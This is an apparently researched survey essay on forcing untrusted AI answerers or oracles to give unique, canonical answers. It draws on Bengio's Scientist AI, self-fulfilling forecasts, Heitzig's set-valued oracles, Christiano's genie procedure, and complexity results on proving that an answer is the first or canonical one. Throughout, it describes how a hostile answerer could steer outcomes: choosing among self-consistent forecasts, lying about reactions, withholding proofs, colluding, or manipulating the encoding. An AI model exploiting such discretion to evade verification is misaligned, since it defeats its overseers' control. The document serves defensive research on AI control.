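*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals in the world. It starts with prior probabilities for many theories, updates them on its data and averages the theories' predictions, weighted by their updated probabilities. The result is the Bayesian posterior, which is the only correct answer given the prior and the data. Suppose two theories are equally likely at first, one saying that a drug cures 80 per cent of patients and the other 20 per cent. If the drug cures the first patient, the theories' probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, so the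 probability that it cures the next patient is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Bengio and colleagues consider it critical that each question have only one correct answer, because a hidden agent could use a choice among equally correct answers to steer events. They identify one gap in the mathematics, which appears when a question asks for the probability of A given B and B is impossible. That probability is the probability of both divided by the probability of B, so it becomes zero divided by zero, and every answer fits. They propose avoiding questions with contradictory assumptions.

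Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the idea in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, written at LawZero, Bengio's research organisation. They require a training objective that is zero for the exact posterior and positive for every other predictor. "Disinterested" means that training gives the predictor no stake in the outcomes of its answers. The training data are fixed, and training may not reward a predictor for the effects of its answers after release.

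The target is unique, but a real predictor only approximates it and can be slightly wrong in many ways. Bengio and colleagues therefore bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. They multiply two quantities, the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of error before training and the largest factor by which training can raise that share. For illustration, if the share were one in a billion and training raised it at most a thousandfold, the chance would be at most one in a million. They argue that both quantities should be small but don't measure them, and they leave aside cases where someone has rigged the prior or the data.

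Unlike with the mathematical oracles, a verifier also can't confirm that this proposal's answers are correct in realistic cases. Nobody can compute the exact posterior, so a checker can't tell a correct 0.68 from a slanted 0.71. Having only one correct answer therefore constrains a properly trained predictor but does much less against a hostile one.

### Predictions that change their own outcome

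A published forecast can affect the event it describes. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors read the answer too, and it affects how much they invest and how hard everyone works. Heitzig's formula for their reaction gives these values:

| Published chance of success | Actual chance after publication |
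|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.855 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 |

Forecasts of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.90 for the startup's chance of success are all self-consistent, because each is correct once people have read it. An oracle that must be accurate can therefore still choose whether the startup has a 10% or a 90% chance of succeeding.

Bengio and colleagues give an example with even more freedom. A marker moves one step left or right at a time, and its chance of moving right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is perfectly accurate. There are 51 such forecasts to two decimal places, so the predictor has about 5.7 bits of discretion at each step. Over 100 steps, it could move the marker an average of 50 places right by always publishing 0.75, or 50 left with 0.25.

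One solution is to ask the predictor what would happen if the system published a particular number. This question has one correct answer for each number. The scaffold, which is ordinary code around the predictor, then chooses which number to publish. It must follow explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the safer of two self-consistent forecasts. The system may still have several valid forecasts to choose from, but humans decide how it chooses.

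Another approach is to ask an oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke train this "counterfactual oracle" by hiding its answer on a few random occasions and rewarding it for accuracy only on those. In their experiment, an oracle predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Once the public saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the prediction. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the public saw a prediction of 6. The oracle's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones.

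The answer is unique, but it describes a world in which the user never reads it. Heitzig objects that this premise becomes false once the user reads the answer. Having several oracles creates another problem. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine two companies that each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own forecast but accounts for the effect of the other's, and the two can still settle on a self-fulfilling forecast.

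### Heitzig's set-valued oracle

People consult oracles to act on the answers, so Heitzig wants to keep the forecast's influence but remove the oracle's choice. The oracle reports a set of probabilities, C, instead of a single number. The chance of success after it reports C is f(C).

Requiring only that f(C) be in C isn't enough. The sets {0.10} and {0.90} both pass, with nothing smaller to prefer to them, and the useless answer "somewhere between 0 and 1" always passes. Heitzig's stronger condition allows for readers who narrow the report down and act on some smaller set C′ within it. The report must contain exactly the probabilities that such readings can produce:

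C = F(C), where F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

A set that satisfies this is a fixed point of the operator F. Adding values to C gives readers more subsets to act on, so it can add values to F(C) but never remove any. F is therefore monotone, and by the Knaster-Tarski theorem it has a least fixed point, which is contained in all the others. The oracle must report this least fixed point.

The process for finding it starts with the empty set, which represents declining to answer. In the startup example, declining gives a 0.40 chance of success. The next stage adds 0.31, the reaction to a report of 0.40. The stage after that adds 0.23, the reaction to 0.31 alone, and 0.27, the reaction to 0.31 and 0.40 together. The process approaches a set that contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26 and separate points scattered up to 0.40.

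That is an awkward answer to give a founder, so Heitzig also considers reports that must be intervals. The interval runs from the chance with no forecast to the self-consistent value that repeated questioning would reach from there, provided three conditions hold: higher forecasts never lower the actual chance, small changes in a forecast have small effects, and the reaction to a range never falls outside the reactions to its individual values. The startup example breaks the third condition. Otherwise, the report would be 0.10 to 0.40.

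The least fixed point exists even without these conditions, as long as the oracle has a definite estimate of the reaction to every possible report. Reaching it by repeated steps also requires that reactions vary continuously and that the set include its limits. A version with rounding always finishes, and for a single probability it can be self-consistent to within 0.01.

The user gets a range instead of a single number, and that range may be very wide. The least fixed point can also miss self-consistent forecasts, such as 0.80 and 0.90 here, because the process starts at 0.40 and drifts down. Heitzig offers a variant that includes all self-consistent forecasts, but for the startup it reports 0.10 to 0.90. Somebody must choose between these versions in advance.

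The rule removes the choice of report, but the oracle still supplies the estimates of f. Suppose a hostile oracle claimed that the startup's chance without any forecast was 0.85 instead of 0.40. Under the interval rule, the report would become 0.85 to 0.90, and investors who believed it could make it come true. The outcome wouldn't expose the lie, because the false estimate was about what would happen if no forecast were published, and one was. Heitzig lists how to estimate reactions to unpublished reports as an open question, and suggests training the predictor only for accuracy, with no learning signal from which report the rule selects.

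## The case for a fixed rule such as the first answer in dictionary order

A verifier can give a question with many valid answers a single acceptable one by adding a rule that picks among them. If the rule is "give the valid answer that comes first in dictionary order", an answerer that follows it has nothing left to choose. The verifier can then ask ordinary questions about schedules, proofs and designs, not just those that happen to have one answer. The hard part is making an untrusted answerer follow the rule, because a program that can check whether an answer is valid usually can't check whether it is the first valid one.

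### Christiano's prefix procedure

Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* describes a way to assemble the first answer from yes-or-no replies. The user conjures a new genie for each question. The genie hands its proof to the filter, which tells the user only whether the proof passed. The user frees the genie if it did and destroys the genie if it didn't. Christiano assumes that each genie cares most about its own release.

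The user first asks for a proof one bit long, then two bits, and so on until a genie succeeds. The user then works out the bits from left to right by asking for proofs of that length with particular beginnings.

For example, suppose exactly four strings are valid: 101, 110, 0010 and 01101.

| Question | Reply | Strings still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Can you find a valid string of length 1? | No | All four |
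| Of length 2? | No | All four |
| Of length 3? | Yes | 101, 110 |
| Of length 3, beginning with 0? | No | 101, 110 |
| Beginning with 10? | Yes | 101 |
| Beginning with 100? | No | 101 |

The user now knows the answer is 101 without having read anything a genie wrote, and can confirm it by running the checker on 101.

The procedure puts shorter strings first, so 101 comes before 0010, although an ordinary dictionary would reverse them. In plain dictionary order, there might be no first valid answer. For example, if the valid answers were all the strings made of any number of 0s followed by a single 1, then 01 would come before 1, 001 before 01, and so on without end.

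The example takes six questions for three bits, which matches Christiano's count of two questions per bit, one to establish the length and one to establish the value. He calls the method very inefficient. The ten-million-bit proof he uses as an illustration would need twenty million questions. Asking them one after another, at the ten-minute interval he suggests for the filter, would take about 380 years.

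A binary search over possible lengths would reduce the first ten million questions to a few dozen. The other ten million are harder to avoid, because k yes-or-no replies can distinguish at most 2^k strings. Christiano's variant with random constraints would need only about 80 questions for a proof of a trillion bits, but it yields a random proof instead of the first one.

### Why the genie should have no influence

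The filter never reports "yes" without a valid proof, so a genie can't fake success. A genie that has no proof gets a "no" whatever it does, so in Christiano's words it "has literally no agency". One reader of the essay pointed out that a genie asked for a one-bit proof of the Riemann hypothesis cannot succeed.

A genie that has a suitable proof could still withhold it, but withholding it means destruction, which by assumption is the outcome the genie most wants to avoid. So each reply depends on what the genie can find, not on what it would like the user to read. Since the replies determine the final string, Christiano concludes that the genie had "exactly zero influence" over which solution emerged, in a sense he calls strong but difficult to formalize.

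Another reader asked why the user shouldn't just request the shortest proof in plain English and threaten to punish lies. Christiano replied that punishing a lie requires detecting it, and the user has no way to tell whether a shorter proof exists. In his procedure the only possible lie is to withhold a proof, which looks the same as failing to find one. The user punishes both, so he never has to tell them apart.

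The outcome then depends entirely on whether the "no" replies are true. If the genie in the example withheld 101 at the fifth question, the user would go on to find 110, and the checker would accept it. Christiano later withdrew the scheme after readers argued that separate genies might cooperate by withholding proofs.

### "First" and "first that it can find"

A reader suggested asking the genie a single question, to which it would reply with a solution and a proof that no shorter solution exists. The filter would check both but release only the solution. Christiano answered that a hundred smart people could probably prove the Riemann hypothesis in a hundred years, but he very much doubted that they could find its shortest proof, let alone prove that it was the shortest. He wanted only the shortest proof the AI system could find, and said that this was why "no influence" was so subtle to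 formalize.

The true first answer depends only on the question and the encoding, so an answerer can't affect it. But the first answer that a particular system can find also depends on the system's abilities. Two honest answerers with different training could follow the same procedure and find different proofs. In the example, an honest answerer that is bad at finding strings beginning with 10 will lead the user to 110, so whoever shaped its abilities has influenced the result, perhaps without meaning to.

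The result can even depend on how the user asks. A system may fail to find any proof that begins with 0 but quickly find one if told that it begins with 0110. The procedure never gives that hint, because after the first failure it moves on to proofs that begin with 1. "The first proof the system can find" is therefore not a fixed property of the system, so it is hard to define what the system must be unable to influence.

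### What the true first answer costs

Complexity theorists study how much computation this requires through satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that the formula is true. Any search problem with quickly checkable answers can be rewritten in this form. If we write 0 for false and 1 for true, each satisfying assignment is a string, and the strings have a dictionary order.

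Krentel (1988), in *The complexity of optimization problems*, showed that finding the first or last satisfying assignment is as hard as any task a fast program could do with an unlimited supply of correct answers to NP questions. Unlike with Christiano's genies, the "no" answers are assumed to be as reliable as the "yes" answers.

One half of the result is the prefix procedure, which Reith and Vollmer give as a short algorithm in *The Complexity of Computing Optimal Assignments of Generalized Propositional Formulae*. The algorithm first checks whether any solution exists. It then sets each variable in turn to 0 if the formula can still be satisfied that way, and otherwise to 1, which takes one check per variable.

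The other half shows that the first or last assignment contains the results of a whole series of NP questions. *Unary negation* (2013) outlines the argument for the last assignment:

1. Take any fast program that asks a series of NP questions, where later questions may depend on earlier replies. Write a formula whose satisfying assignments describe possible runs of the program, with one variable for each reply, set to 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".
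2. Require a witness for every "yes", but accept every "no" without evidence. Some satisfying assignments will then describe runs in which a reply is falsely "no".
3. Put the reply variables at the front of the string, in the order of the questions, and find the last satisfying assignment in dictionary order. It sets the first reply to 1 if any witness exists, then does the same for the second, and so on. Every reply in it is therefore correct.

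The false "no" in the second step is the same lie that Christiano's filter can't detect. The last assignment can't contain a false "no", because changing it to a true "yes" would give a later string. Swapping 0 and 1 gives the same result for the first assignment.

An answerer that can settle any NP question can find the first answer by asking about as many questions as there are variables. Asking them all at once probably won't work. Buhrman, Kadin and Thierauf (1994), in *Functions Computable with Nonadaptive Queries to NP*, study programs that must write down all their questions before seeing any reply. If such a program could find the first satisfying assignment, then by Krentel's result every fast program that asks NP questions could be replaced by a fast one that asks them all at once, which nobody has shown. They also cite a theorem by Watanabe and Toda that, unless NP equals coNP,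 a fast program can't in general find the first assignment with a single call to a solver that returns an arbitrary satisfying assignment.

A verifier that checks only part of the string doesn't avoid the difficulty either. *Price of Coupling in Multilevel Linear Programming* (2026) restates Krentel's classification and notes that deciding the final bit of the last assignment is as hard as any yes-or-no question in the corresponding class.

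### Proving that an answer is first

Suppose an answerer submits 101 and claims that it is the first valid string in the earlier example. One run of the checker shows that 101 is valid, but showing that it is first requires ruling out the 11 strings before it (the six shorter ones and the five from 000 to 100). A string of 100 bits could have more than 10^30 strings before it.

An answer is first in dictionary order only if no earlier answer passes verification. That is a coNP claim, so it has no known short certificate in general. Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (2017) note in *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* that verifying the first satisfying assignment seems to require the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

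An interactive proof can avoid this problem. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the sum-check protocol, which can confirm the exact number of solutions to a problem, can also prove that a witness is first. The verifier writes a formula that equals 1 for each witness earlier than the submitted one and 0 for every other string. The answerer then proves that the formula's values add up to zero.

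For instance, the valid strings for "x or y" are 01, 10 and 11. Only 00 comes before 01, so the formula is (x + y − xy)(1 − x)(1 − y). The first factor is 0 when the string is invalid, and the other two make the product 0 unless x and y are both 0. The formula equals 0 for all four strings, so 01 is the first valid one.

With this proof, the verifier doesn't have to trust any "no" or know what the answerer wants. A dishonest answerer can get its submission rejected, but has almost no chance of getting a later string accepted as the first. Apart from that small chance of error, its only choice is whether to cooperate.

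The number of rounds in sum-check, however, grows with the number of variables, so a string of a million bits would need at least a million rounds. The answerer also needs far more computing power than it took to find the string. In the straightforward version, computing its first message for 100 variables requires adding up values over all 2^100 combinations. Goldwasser and colleagues assume an answerer with the power of PSPACE, which is believed to be much greater than that of NP. An AI system that can find a brilliant proof or chip layout may have far less power than that. Christiano's procedure requires much less of the answerer because it relies on incentives instead of proof.

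### When any answer is easy and the first is not

Asking for the first answer can make an easy question hard. Suppose a host draws up a guest list under two kinds of rule. One kind requires at least one of three named people, and the other requires a third person whenever two others both come. Inviting everybody satisfies every rule, so finding a valid list is easy. Each list can be written as a string, with a 1 for each person invited and a 0 for each person left out. Reith and Vollmer's results, which classify formulas by the kinds of condition they contain, imply that finding the first valid string in dictionary order is as hard as finding the first satisfying assignment of any formula. Even deciding whether there is a valid list other than "everybody" is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any question in NP.

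For some other kinds of rule, a fast program can find the first list without help. This is true, for example, when each rule involves at most two people, or when every rule requires an odd or an even number of guests from some group.

A fixed rule has a different kind of drawback in parallel computing, where many processors work on a problem at once. Suppose some pairs of tasks conflict and can't run together. A maximal independent set is a group of tasks with no conflicts, where adding any other task would create one. *A Simple Parallel Algorithm for the Maximal Independent Set Problem* (Luby, 1986) describes the obvious method, which goes through the tasks in order and accepts each one that doesn't conflict with a task already accepted. This produces the lexicographically first set, which includes the earliest tasks wherever possible.

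The obvious method is fast on one processor, but each decision may depend on the ones before it. Cook proved that producing this particular set is P-complete. A very fast parallel method for it would therefore give us one for every problem in P, which most theorists think is impossible.

If any maximal set will do, the work is easy to divide. Luby's simplest algorithm assigns each task a random number and adds a task to the set if its number is lower than those of all the tasks it conflicts with. It then removes the added tasks and any that conflict with them from the pool, and repeats. The expected number of repetitions grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks, which is about 20 for a million tasks.

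In this case the verifier can run the obvious method itself, so it doesn't need an untrusted answerer, and requiring the first set only adds time. The extra time also comes from this particular rule rather than from requiring a single answer. Luby converts a slightly more complicated version of the algorithm into one that uses no randomness, so it returns the same set on every run and is still fast in parallel.

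### Who chooses the order

Which answer comes first in dictionary order depends on how someone chose to write the answers as strings. Suppose there are three tasks and task 2 conflicts with the other two. The two maximal conflict-free sets are {1, 3} and {2}. If 0 marks an included task and 1 an excluded one, the sets become 010 and 101, and {1, 3} comes first. If 1 marks an included task, they become 101 and 010, and {2} comes first.

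The same swap of the two symbols turns the last set in dictionary order into the first, which can decide whether the rule is practical. *On generating all maximal independent sets* (1988) gives a method that lists all the sets in dictionary order with only a short wait between one and the next, and shows that no such method exists for the reverse order unless P equals NP. Just checking that a given set is the last one is as hard as any coNP question.

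Dictionary order also favors some outcomes over others. For the eight talks, the rule always gives ABCDEFGH, so talk A gets the same advantage as it would from an answerer that used 3 bits of selection to put it first. If the labels follow the alphabetical order of the titles, a speaker can get the opening slot by choosing a title that comes first alphabetically.

Whoever assigns the labels can get any of the 40,320 schedules by labelling the talks in the desired order, so all 15.3 bits of discretion pass from the answerer to that person. The order of the variables has the same effect for logical formulas, as does the choice of notation for proofs. Giving a long lemma a one-character name shortens every proof that uses it, which can change which proof is shortest.

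The rule therefore protects the verifier only if the answerer has no say in the encoding. An answerer that helps translate a request into formal language may be able to name and order the variables, and so could regain all the influence the rule removed. A verifier can reduce this risk by fixing the encoding before it consults the answerer, preferably through a convention that predates the question. Assigning the labels at random would also stop the rule from favouring talk A, but the choice would then be random instead of fixed.

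Even an encoding that nobody has manipulated can favour dangerous answers. For example, asking for the shortest program that passes a set of tests favours programs that leave out every safeguard the tests don't require.

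## Finding and proving a canonical answer by any rule

Dictionary order is only one rule for singling out an answer. Theorists call the answer that any such rule picks "canonical." Some less obvious rule might take much less computation to follow or to check.

### Randomized programs that repeat themselves

Suppose a verifier needs a prime number exactly n bits long. The easy method is to test random n-bit numbers until one is prime. Primality tests are fast, and about one 1,000-bit number in 700 is prime, so the search soon ends. But nearly every run finds a different prime. Even at ten bits there are 75 primes, so anyone who controls the random choices has about 6.2 bits of discretion.

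Gat and Goldwasser (2011), in *Probabilistic Search Algorithms with Unique Answers and Their Cryptographic Applications*, introduced algorithms that use randomness but give the same valid answer on nearly every run. They called these Bellagio algorithms, but the usual name is now pseudodeterministic algorithms. According to *Pseudodeterministic Communication Complexity* (2025), Huynh and Nordström arrived at the idea independently while studying the complexity of proofs. The definition requires that two runs on the same input, with separate random choices, agree with probability approaching 1 as inputs get longer. Repeating the algorithm can make disagreements so rare that no fast program could distinguish it from one that uses no randomness.

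The smallest n-bit prime looks like an obvious canonical choice. A program can start at 2^(n−1) and test upwards, which for 1,000 bits typically takes a few hundred tests. Cramér's conjecture about the gaps between primes implies that this search is always fast. But the best proven limit on a gap between n-bit primes is about 2^(0.525n), and the fastest deterministic method with a proven running time takes about 2^(0.5n) steps. A proof that the search is always fast is therefore missing, but a verifier that needs a canonical prime today can run the search and expect it to finish.

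Gat and Goldwasser also showed that a problem has a pseudodeterministic algorithm exactly when a fast program without randomness can solve it by asking yes-or-no questions that a fast randomized program answers reliably. The program can, for example, ask for the canonical answer one bit at a time. *Probabilistic Search Algorithms and their Cryptographic Applications*, a comment on their paper from Oded's choices, explains why every question needs a reliable reply. Suppose a program looks for a prime by repeatedly halving the range and keeping the half with more primes, which it estimates by random sampling. When the halves contain nearly equal numbers of primes, the estimate will favour different halves on different runs, and the runs will end at different primes.

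### A canonical prime at infinitely many lengths

Gat and Goldwasser's main open problem was whether a pseudodeterministic algorithm could find primes in polynomial time. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial-Time Pseudodeterministic Construction of Primes*, proved that one can at infinitely many lengths. Their theorem covers any property of strings that a fast program can test and that isn't too rare, meaning that at least a share 1/n^ρ of the n-bit strings have it, for some constant ρ. For each such property there is a fast randomized algorithm and a sequence of canonical strings, one for each length n, with these guarantees:

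- At every length, the algorithm outputs the canonical string or nothing, except with probability at most 2^−n.
- At infinitely many lengths, it outputs the canonical string with probability at least 1 − 2^−n.

The algorithm is safe to run, but at the remaining lengths it may never output anything, so it may be useless at the length the verifier needs.

The proof repeats one argument at longer and longer lengths. It begins with a slow search that tests all n-bit numbers in order and returns the smallest prime. An improved version of a theorem by Chen and Tell then shows that at least one of these is true:

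1. A fast randomized program can reproduce the result of the slow search, which makes the smallest n-bit prime a canonical prime that is quick to find.
2. A program can turn the slow search into a list of longer strings, each n^β bits long for some constant β, and at least one of them is prime. Testing this list in order takes far less time than testing every number of the new length.

If only the second is true, the argument repeats with the new search. Each round either succeeds or makes the search faster relative to the length of the prime, until the search takes polynomial time.

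Nobody knows in advance which round will succeed, and the lengths grow extremely fast. In a simplified version of the argument, β is at least 2. With β = 2, a chain that starts at 1,000 bits goes to a million bits and then a trillion. It needs about seven rounds, and by then the primes are around 10^384 bits long. The proof guarantees success at one or more lengths in the chain, but not at any particular length that people use.

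Chen and colleagues also point out that the canonical prime depends on the code of the primality test. All correct tests accept the same numbers, but a different test, or a rewritten version of the same one, might lead to a different prime. This is another instance of the encoding problem. An answerer that supplies the test could try many versions and submit one that leads to a prime it prefers.

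More recent constructions that use these techniques are also restricted to infinitely many lengths. *Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries* (2026) applies the repeated argument to a different target, tables of functions that only very large circuits can compute. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (2026) covers properties that a fast program can test only with an oracle for a problem in PSPACE. For any positive constant γ, its construction takes time 2^(n^γ) and needs n^γ bits of extra information for each length.

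Finding canonical irreducible polynomials, which cannot be factored and play the same role among polynomials as primes do among whole numbers, has proved easier than finding canonical primes. *Pseudo-Deterministic Construction of Irreducible Polynomials over Finite Fields* (2024) gives a fast pseudodeterministic algorithm for finding them in any degree. *Pseudo-deterministic Quantum Algorithms* (2026) gives efficient quantum algorithms that find canonical answers to several search problems, including searching an unsorted list. However, many of the quantum algorithms with the largest speed-ups measure a superposition of exponentially many candidate answers, and this step appears unavoidable.

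The main open question is whether every search problem that a fast randomized program can solve and check has a fast pseudodeterministic algorithm. Holden (2018) proved a much weaker version in *A Note on Unconditional Subexponential-Time Pseudo-deterministic Algorithms for BPP Search Problems*. His algorithms take subexponential rather than polynomial time, and they work for infinitely many input lengths rather than all, and on most inputs rather than every one.

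### When the answerer has to prove it

A pseudodeterministic algorithm protects the verifier only if somebody trustworthy runs it. An untrusted machine could return any prime and report that its random choices produced it. The verifier could compare results from several machines, but with only one it needs a proof that the answer is canonical.

Such proofs would be useful in cryptography, where an authority might choose a prime and a second number that everybody uses to agree on secret keys. The authority could pick a pair with a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that lets it read other people's messages, and the pair would still pass every ordinary check. If the authority could prove that its pair was canonical, users would know that it had no choice of pair. In 2017 Goldwasser and colleagues listed a concrete protocol of this kind as a goal for later work.

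They also defined pseudodeterministic proofs. Each question that has a valid answer must have a canonical one, and an honest answerer must be able to make the verifier output it with probability at least 2/3. Whatever a dishonest answerer does, the verifier must output the canonical answer or nothing, again with probability at least 2/3. If no valid answer exists, the verifier must reject with the same probability. Repeating the proof brings these probabilities close to 1.

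The sum-check protocol meets this definition for every problem in NP, but it requires many rounds and an answerer with enormous computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues asked what is possible if the number of rounds stays constant as the input grows.

### Matching two wiring diagrams

The main positive example is graph isomorphism. Suppose two wiring diagrams are the same apart from their labels. An isomorphism, or matching, pairs each part of one diagram with a part of the other so that the wires correspond. If each diagram has ten parts and a wire between every two of them, there are 3,628,800 matchings, which leaves about 21.8 bits of discretion in choosing one.

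In a smaller example, the first diagram has parts A, B and C, with wires A–B and B–C. The second has parts 1, 2 and 3, with wires 1–3 and 2–3. B must match 3, but A can match either 1 or 2. The first matching in dictionary order is A→1, B→3, C→2. The protocol confirms this as follows:

1. The answerer sends the whole matching, and the verifier checks that the wires correspond.
2. The verifier goes through A, B and C in order. For each part, it lists the unused labels that come before the one the answerer gave. The answerer must show that none of them would have worked, given the matches for the earlier parts.
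3. To test one of these labels, the verifier uses the shuffling test for diagrams that don't match, in which the answerer must say which diagram the verifier secretly picked. Here the verifier first marks the parts with settled matches and the part it is testing, using the same marks in either diagram, and shuffles only the remaining labels.

If the earlier label wouldn't have worked, the two marked diagrams differ in structure, so the answerer can tell them apart. For B, the only label to rule out is 2. A and B are joined by a wire but 1 and 2 are not, so the answerer can easily tell which diagram it has.

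Suppose the answerer instead sends A→2, B→3, C→1. This is a valid matching, but the answerer must show that A could not have matched 1. The verifier marks either A in one diagram or 1 in the other and shuffles the rest. In both cases, the answerer sees a chain of three parts with a mark at one end. It can only guess which diagram it was given, so it will almost certainly fail if the verifier repeats the test.

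The verifier can run all the tests at once, so larger diagrams don't require more rounds. The answerer needs only enough power to tell whether two diagrams match, which is far less than sum-check seems to require. In another version, the answerer proves which relabellings leave the first diagram unchanged. The verifier can then convert any matching into a canonical one by itself, so the answerer's choice of matching doesn't affect the result.

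### Why no rule is likely to work for every question

There is strong evidence that no such rule exists for satisfiability or other NP-complete problems. Hemaspaandra, Naik, Ogihara and Selman proved in 1996 that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level if some rule picked one satisfying assignment for every satisfiable formula and a short certificate could always show which one it picked. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra explain in *The Consequences of Eliminating NP Solutions* (2006) that the hierarchy would collapse even if such rules existed only for the problems with at most two valid answers.

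The proof turns the supposed rule into a way of showing that formulas have no solution:

1. Take two formulas and ask for an assignment that satisfies at least one of them. If there is one, the rule picks a single answer, and the formula that this answer satisfies wins the match. The winner is always satisfiable, and a short certificate proves that it won.
2. Hold a tournament among all satisfiable formulas of length n. Some formula must lose to at least half of the others. Put it on a list, set aside the formulas that beat it, and repeat with the rest. There are at most 2^n formulas and each round removes at least half, so the list has at most n entries.
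3. Every satisfiable formula of length n is now on the list or beats a formula on it. An unsatisfiable formula beats nothing.
4. Anyone who has the list can therefore prove that a formula is unsatisfiable by showing certificates that it lost to every formula on the list.

The list is short and works for every formula of that length. Most theorists doubt that such lists exist, because the lists would make the hierarchy collapse. The rule must pick only one answer because, if certificates could support two, a satisfiable formula might both win and lose the same match, and we could not conclude anything from its losses.

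Goldwasser and colleagues extended the result to interactive proofs with a constant number of rounds. If an NP-complete problem had a pseudodeterministic proof of this kind, the verifier could repeat it until the chance of error on any one input was below 2^−n. There are 2^n inputs of length n, so the chances of error would add up to less than 1, and at least one sequence of coin flips would work for every input, whatever the answerer did. Adding that sequence to the list would turn the interaction into an ordinary certificate. The tournament argument would then apply again, this time collapsing the hierarchy to its third level.

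### What the theorems leave open

These theorems concern rules that work for every input to an NP-complete problem. A verifier asks particular questions, many of which may have canonical answers that are easy to prove. The theorems also allow proofs in which the number of rounds grows with the input, as in sum-check.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that a search problem has canonical answers with short certificates exactly when a fast program can solve it by asking yes-or-no questions whose replies, whether yes or no, have short certificates. For proofs with a constant number of rounds, the replies need short interactive proofs instead. A verifier can therefore judge a proposed rule by asking whether the answerer could prove each bit of the canonical answer, whether 0 or 1. If the rule picks the first satisfying assignment, proving a 1 is the hard part, because it requires showing that no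 satisfying assignment has the same earlier bits followed by a 0.

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies that no player can improve on by changing strategy alone, and some games have many. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether any rule could select one equilibrium and allow a short proof that it is the one selected. They also left open whether constant-round canonical proofs exist for generating primes.

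Verifiers can rule out a few valid answers to any question in NP with little computation. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra describe a method that amounts to requiring each submitted answer to come with, say, five other valid answers that precede it in dictionary order. This rules out the five earliest valid answers. For the eight conference talks, it would reduce the 40,320 valid answers to 40,315, and a question with only five valid answers would be left with none.

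### Canonical proofs that are cheap for both sides

Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden (2020), in *Fine Grained Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, designed "doubly-efficient" proofs to save computing time for a verifier that could solve the problem itself. The answerer runs in polynomial time, and the verifier confirms that an answer is canonical faster than any known method can find any answer.

One of their examples is 3-SUM. Given three lists of n whole numbers, the task is to pick one number from each so that the three add up to zero. The known methods take about n² steps. The canonical answer is the triple that comes first when we compare positions in the first list, then the second, then the third. The answerer sends this triple with three proofs:

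- No solution uses an earlier number from the first list.
- No solution uses the same first number with an earlier number from the second list.
- No solution uses the same first two numbers with an earlier number from the third list.

To prove that there is no solution, the answerer finds a prime p for which fairly few triples have a sum divisible by p, and sends p with a list of all those triples. Any solution would be on the list, because zero is divisible by every prime. The verifier uses a fast method to count the triples whose sum is divisible by p, which confirms that the list is complete. It then checks that none of the listed triples adds up to exactly zero.

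The verifier takes about n^1.5 steps and the answerer about n², ignoring logarithmic factors. For lists of a million numbers, that is roughly a billion steps for the verifier and a trillion for the answerer. The answerer can still choose among suitable primes, so the verifier should release only the triple and discard the proofs.

The same approach works for other problems that have quick-to-check proofs both that a solution exists and that none does. For linear programming, Goemans and colleagues make tiny changes to the objective so that only one solution is best. With d variables and constraints, the verifier's work grows as d², while the work of solving the problem grows as about d^2.37. For d = 10,000, checking would take about 30 times less work than solving if the constant factors were equal.

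## The case for chance, with random constraints set by the verifier

A verifier can also let chance pick the answer by adding random conditions to the question, so that few of the valid answers, ideally only one, still pass. It draws these conditions itself after settling the question and the encoding, so neither the answerer nor whoever labels the options can tell in advance which answers will pass.

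### Thinning the valid set with parities

Valiant and Vazirani (1986) introduced the standard method in *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions*, but for a different purpose. They asked whether a hard search becomes easy when only one solution exists, and showed that it probably doesn't, because a program that could quickly find the solution whenever there is exactly one would give a fast randomized program for every problem in NP. A verifier that narrows its question to one valid answer will therefore usually still need the answerer to find it.

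The method writes each answer as a string of bits and adds parity constraints. For each constraint, the verifier flips a coin for every position to decide whether to include that bit, then flips one more coin to decide whether the included bits must contain an even or an odd number of 1s.

Suppose an answer consists of four yes-or-no choices, and all 16 combinations are valid. The verifier might draw these constraints:

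1. Bits 1 and 3 contain an odd number of 1s. Eight strings remain.
2. Bits 2, 3 and 4 contain an even number of 1s. Four strings remain.
3. Bits 1 and 4 contain an even number of 1s. The strings 0110 and 1101 remain.
4. Bit 3 is 1. Only 0110 remains.

The answerer can now return 0110 or nothing. Together, the constraints form a hash function, which turns a long string into a short one. Each constraint contributes one bit, which is 0 if the string meets the constraint. The verifier accepts only valid answers whose hash is all zeros.

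Any given string meets a random constraint with probability 1/2, because the last coin is equally likely to set the required parity to even or odd. The outcomes for two different strings are also independent, a property called pairwise independence. This holds because the strings differ in at least one position, and the coin that includes or excludes that position makes their parities equally likely to match or differ. With c constraints, one string meets them all with probability 2^−c, and two different strings both do with probability 2^−2c. Larger groups of strings can depend on each other, but the proofs below use only pairwise independence.

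### The chance that exactly one answer survives

Let N be the number of valid answers and p = 2^−c the chance that each survives. The chance that a particular answer survives along with at least one other is at most (N − 1)p². It is therefore the only survivor with probability at least p − (N − 1)p². Two answers can't both be the only survivor, so we can add up these chances for all N answers:

P(exactly one survives) ≥ Np(1 − (N − 1)p).

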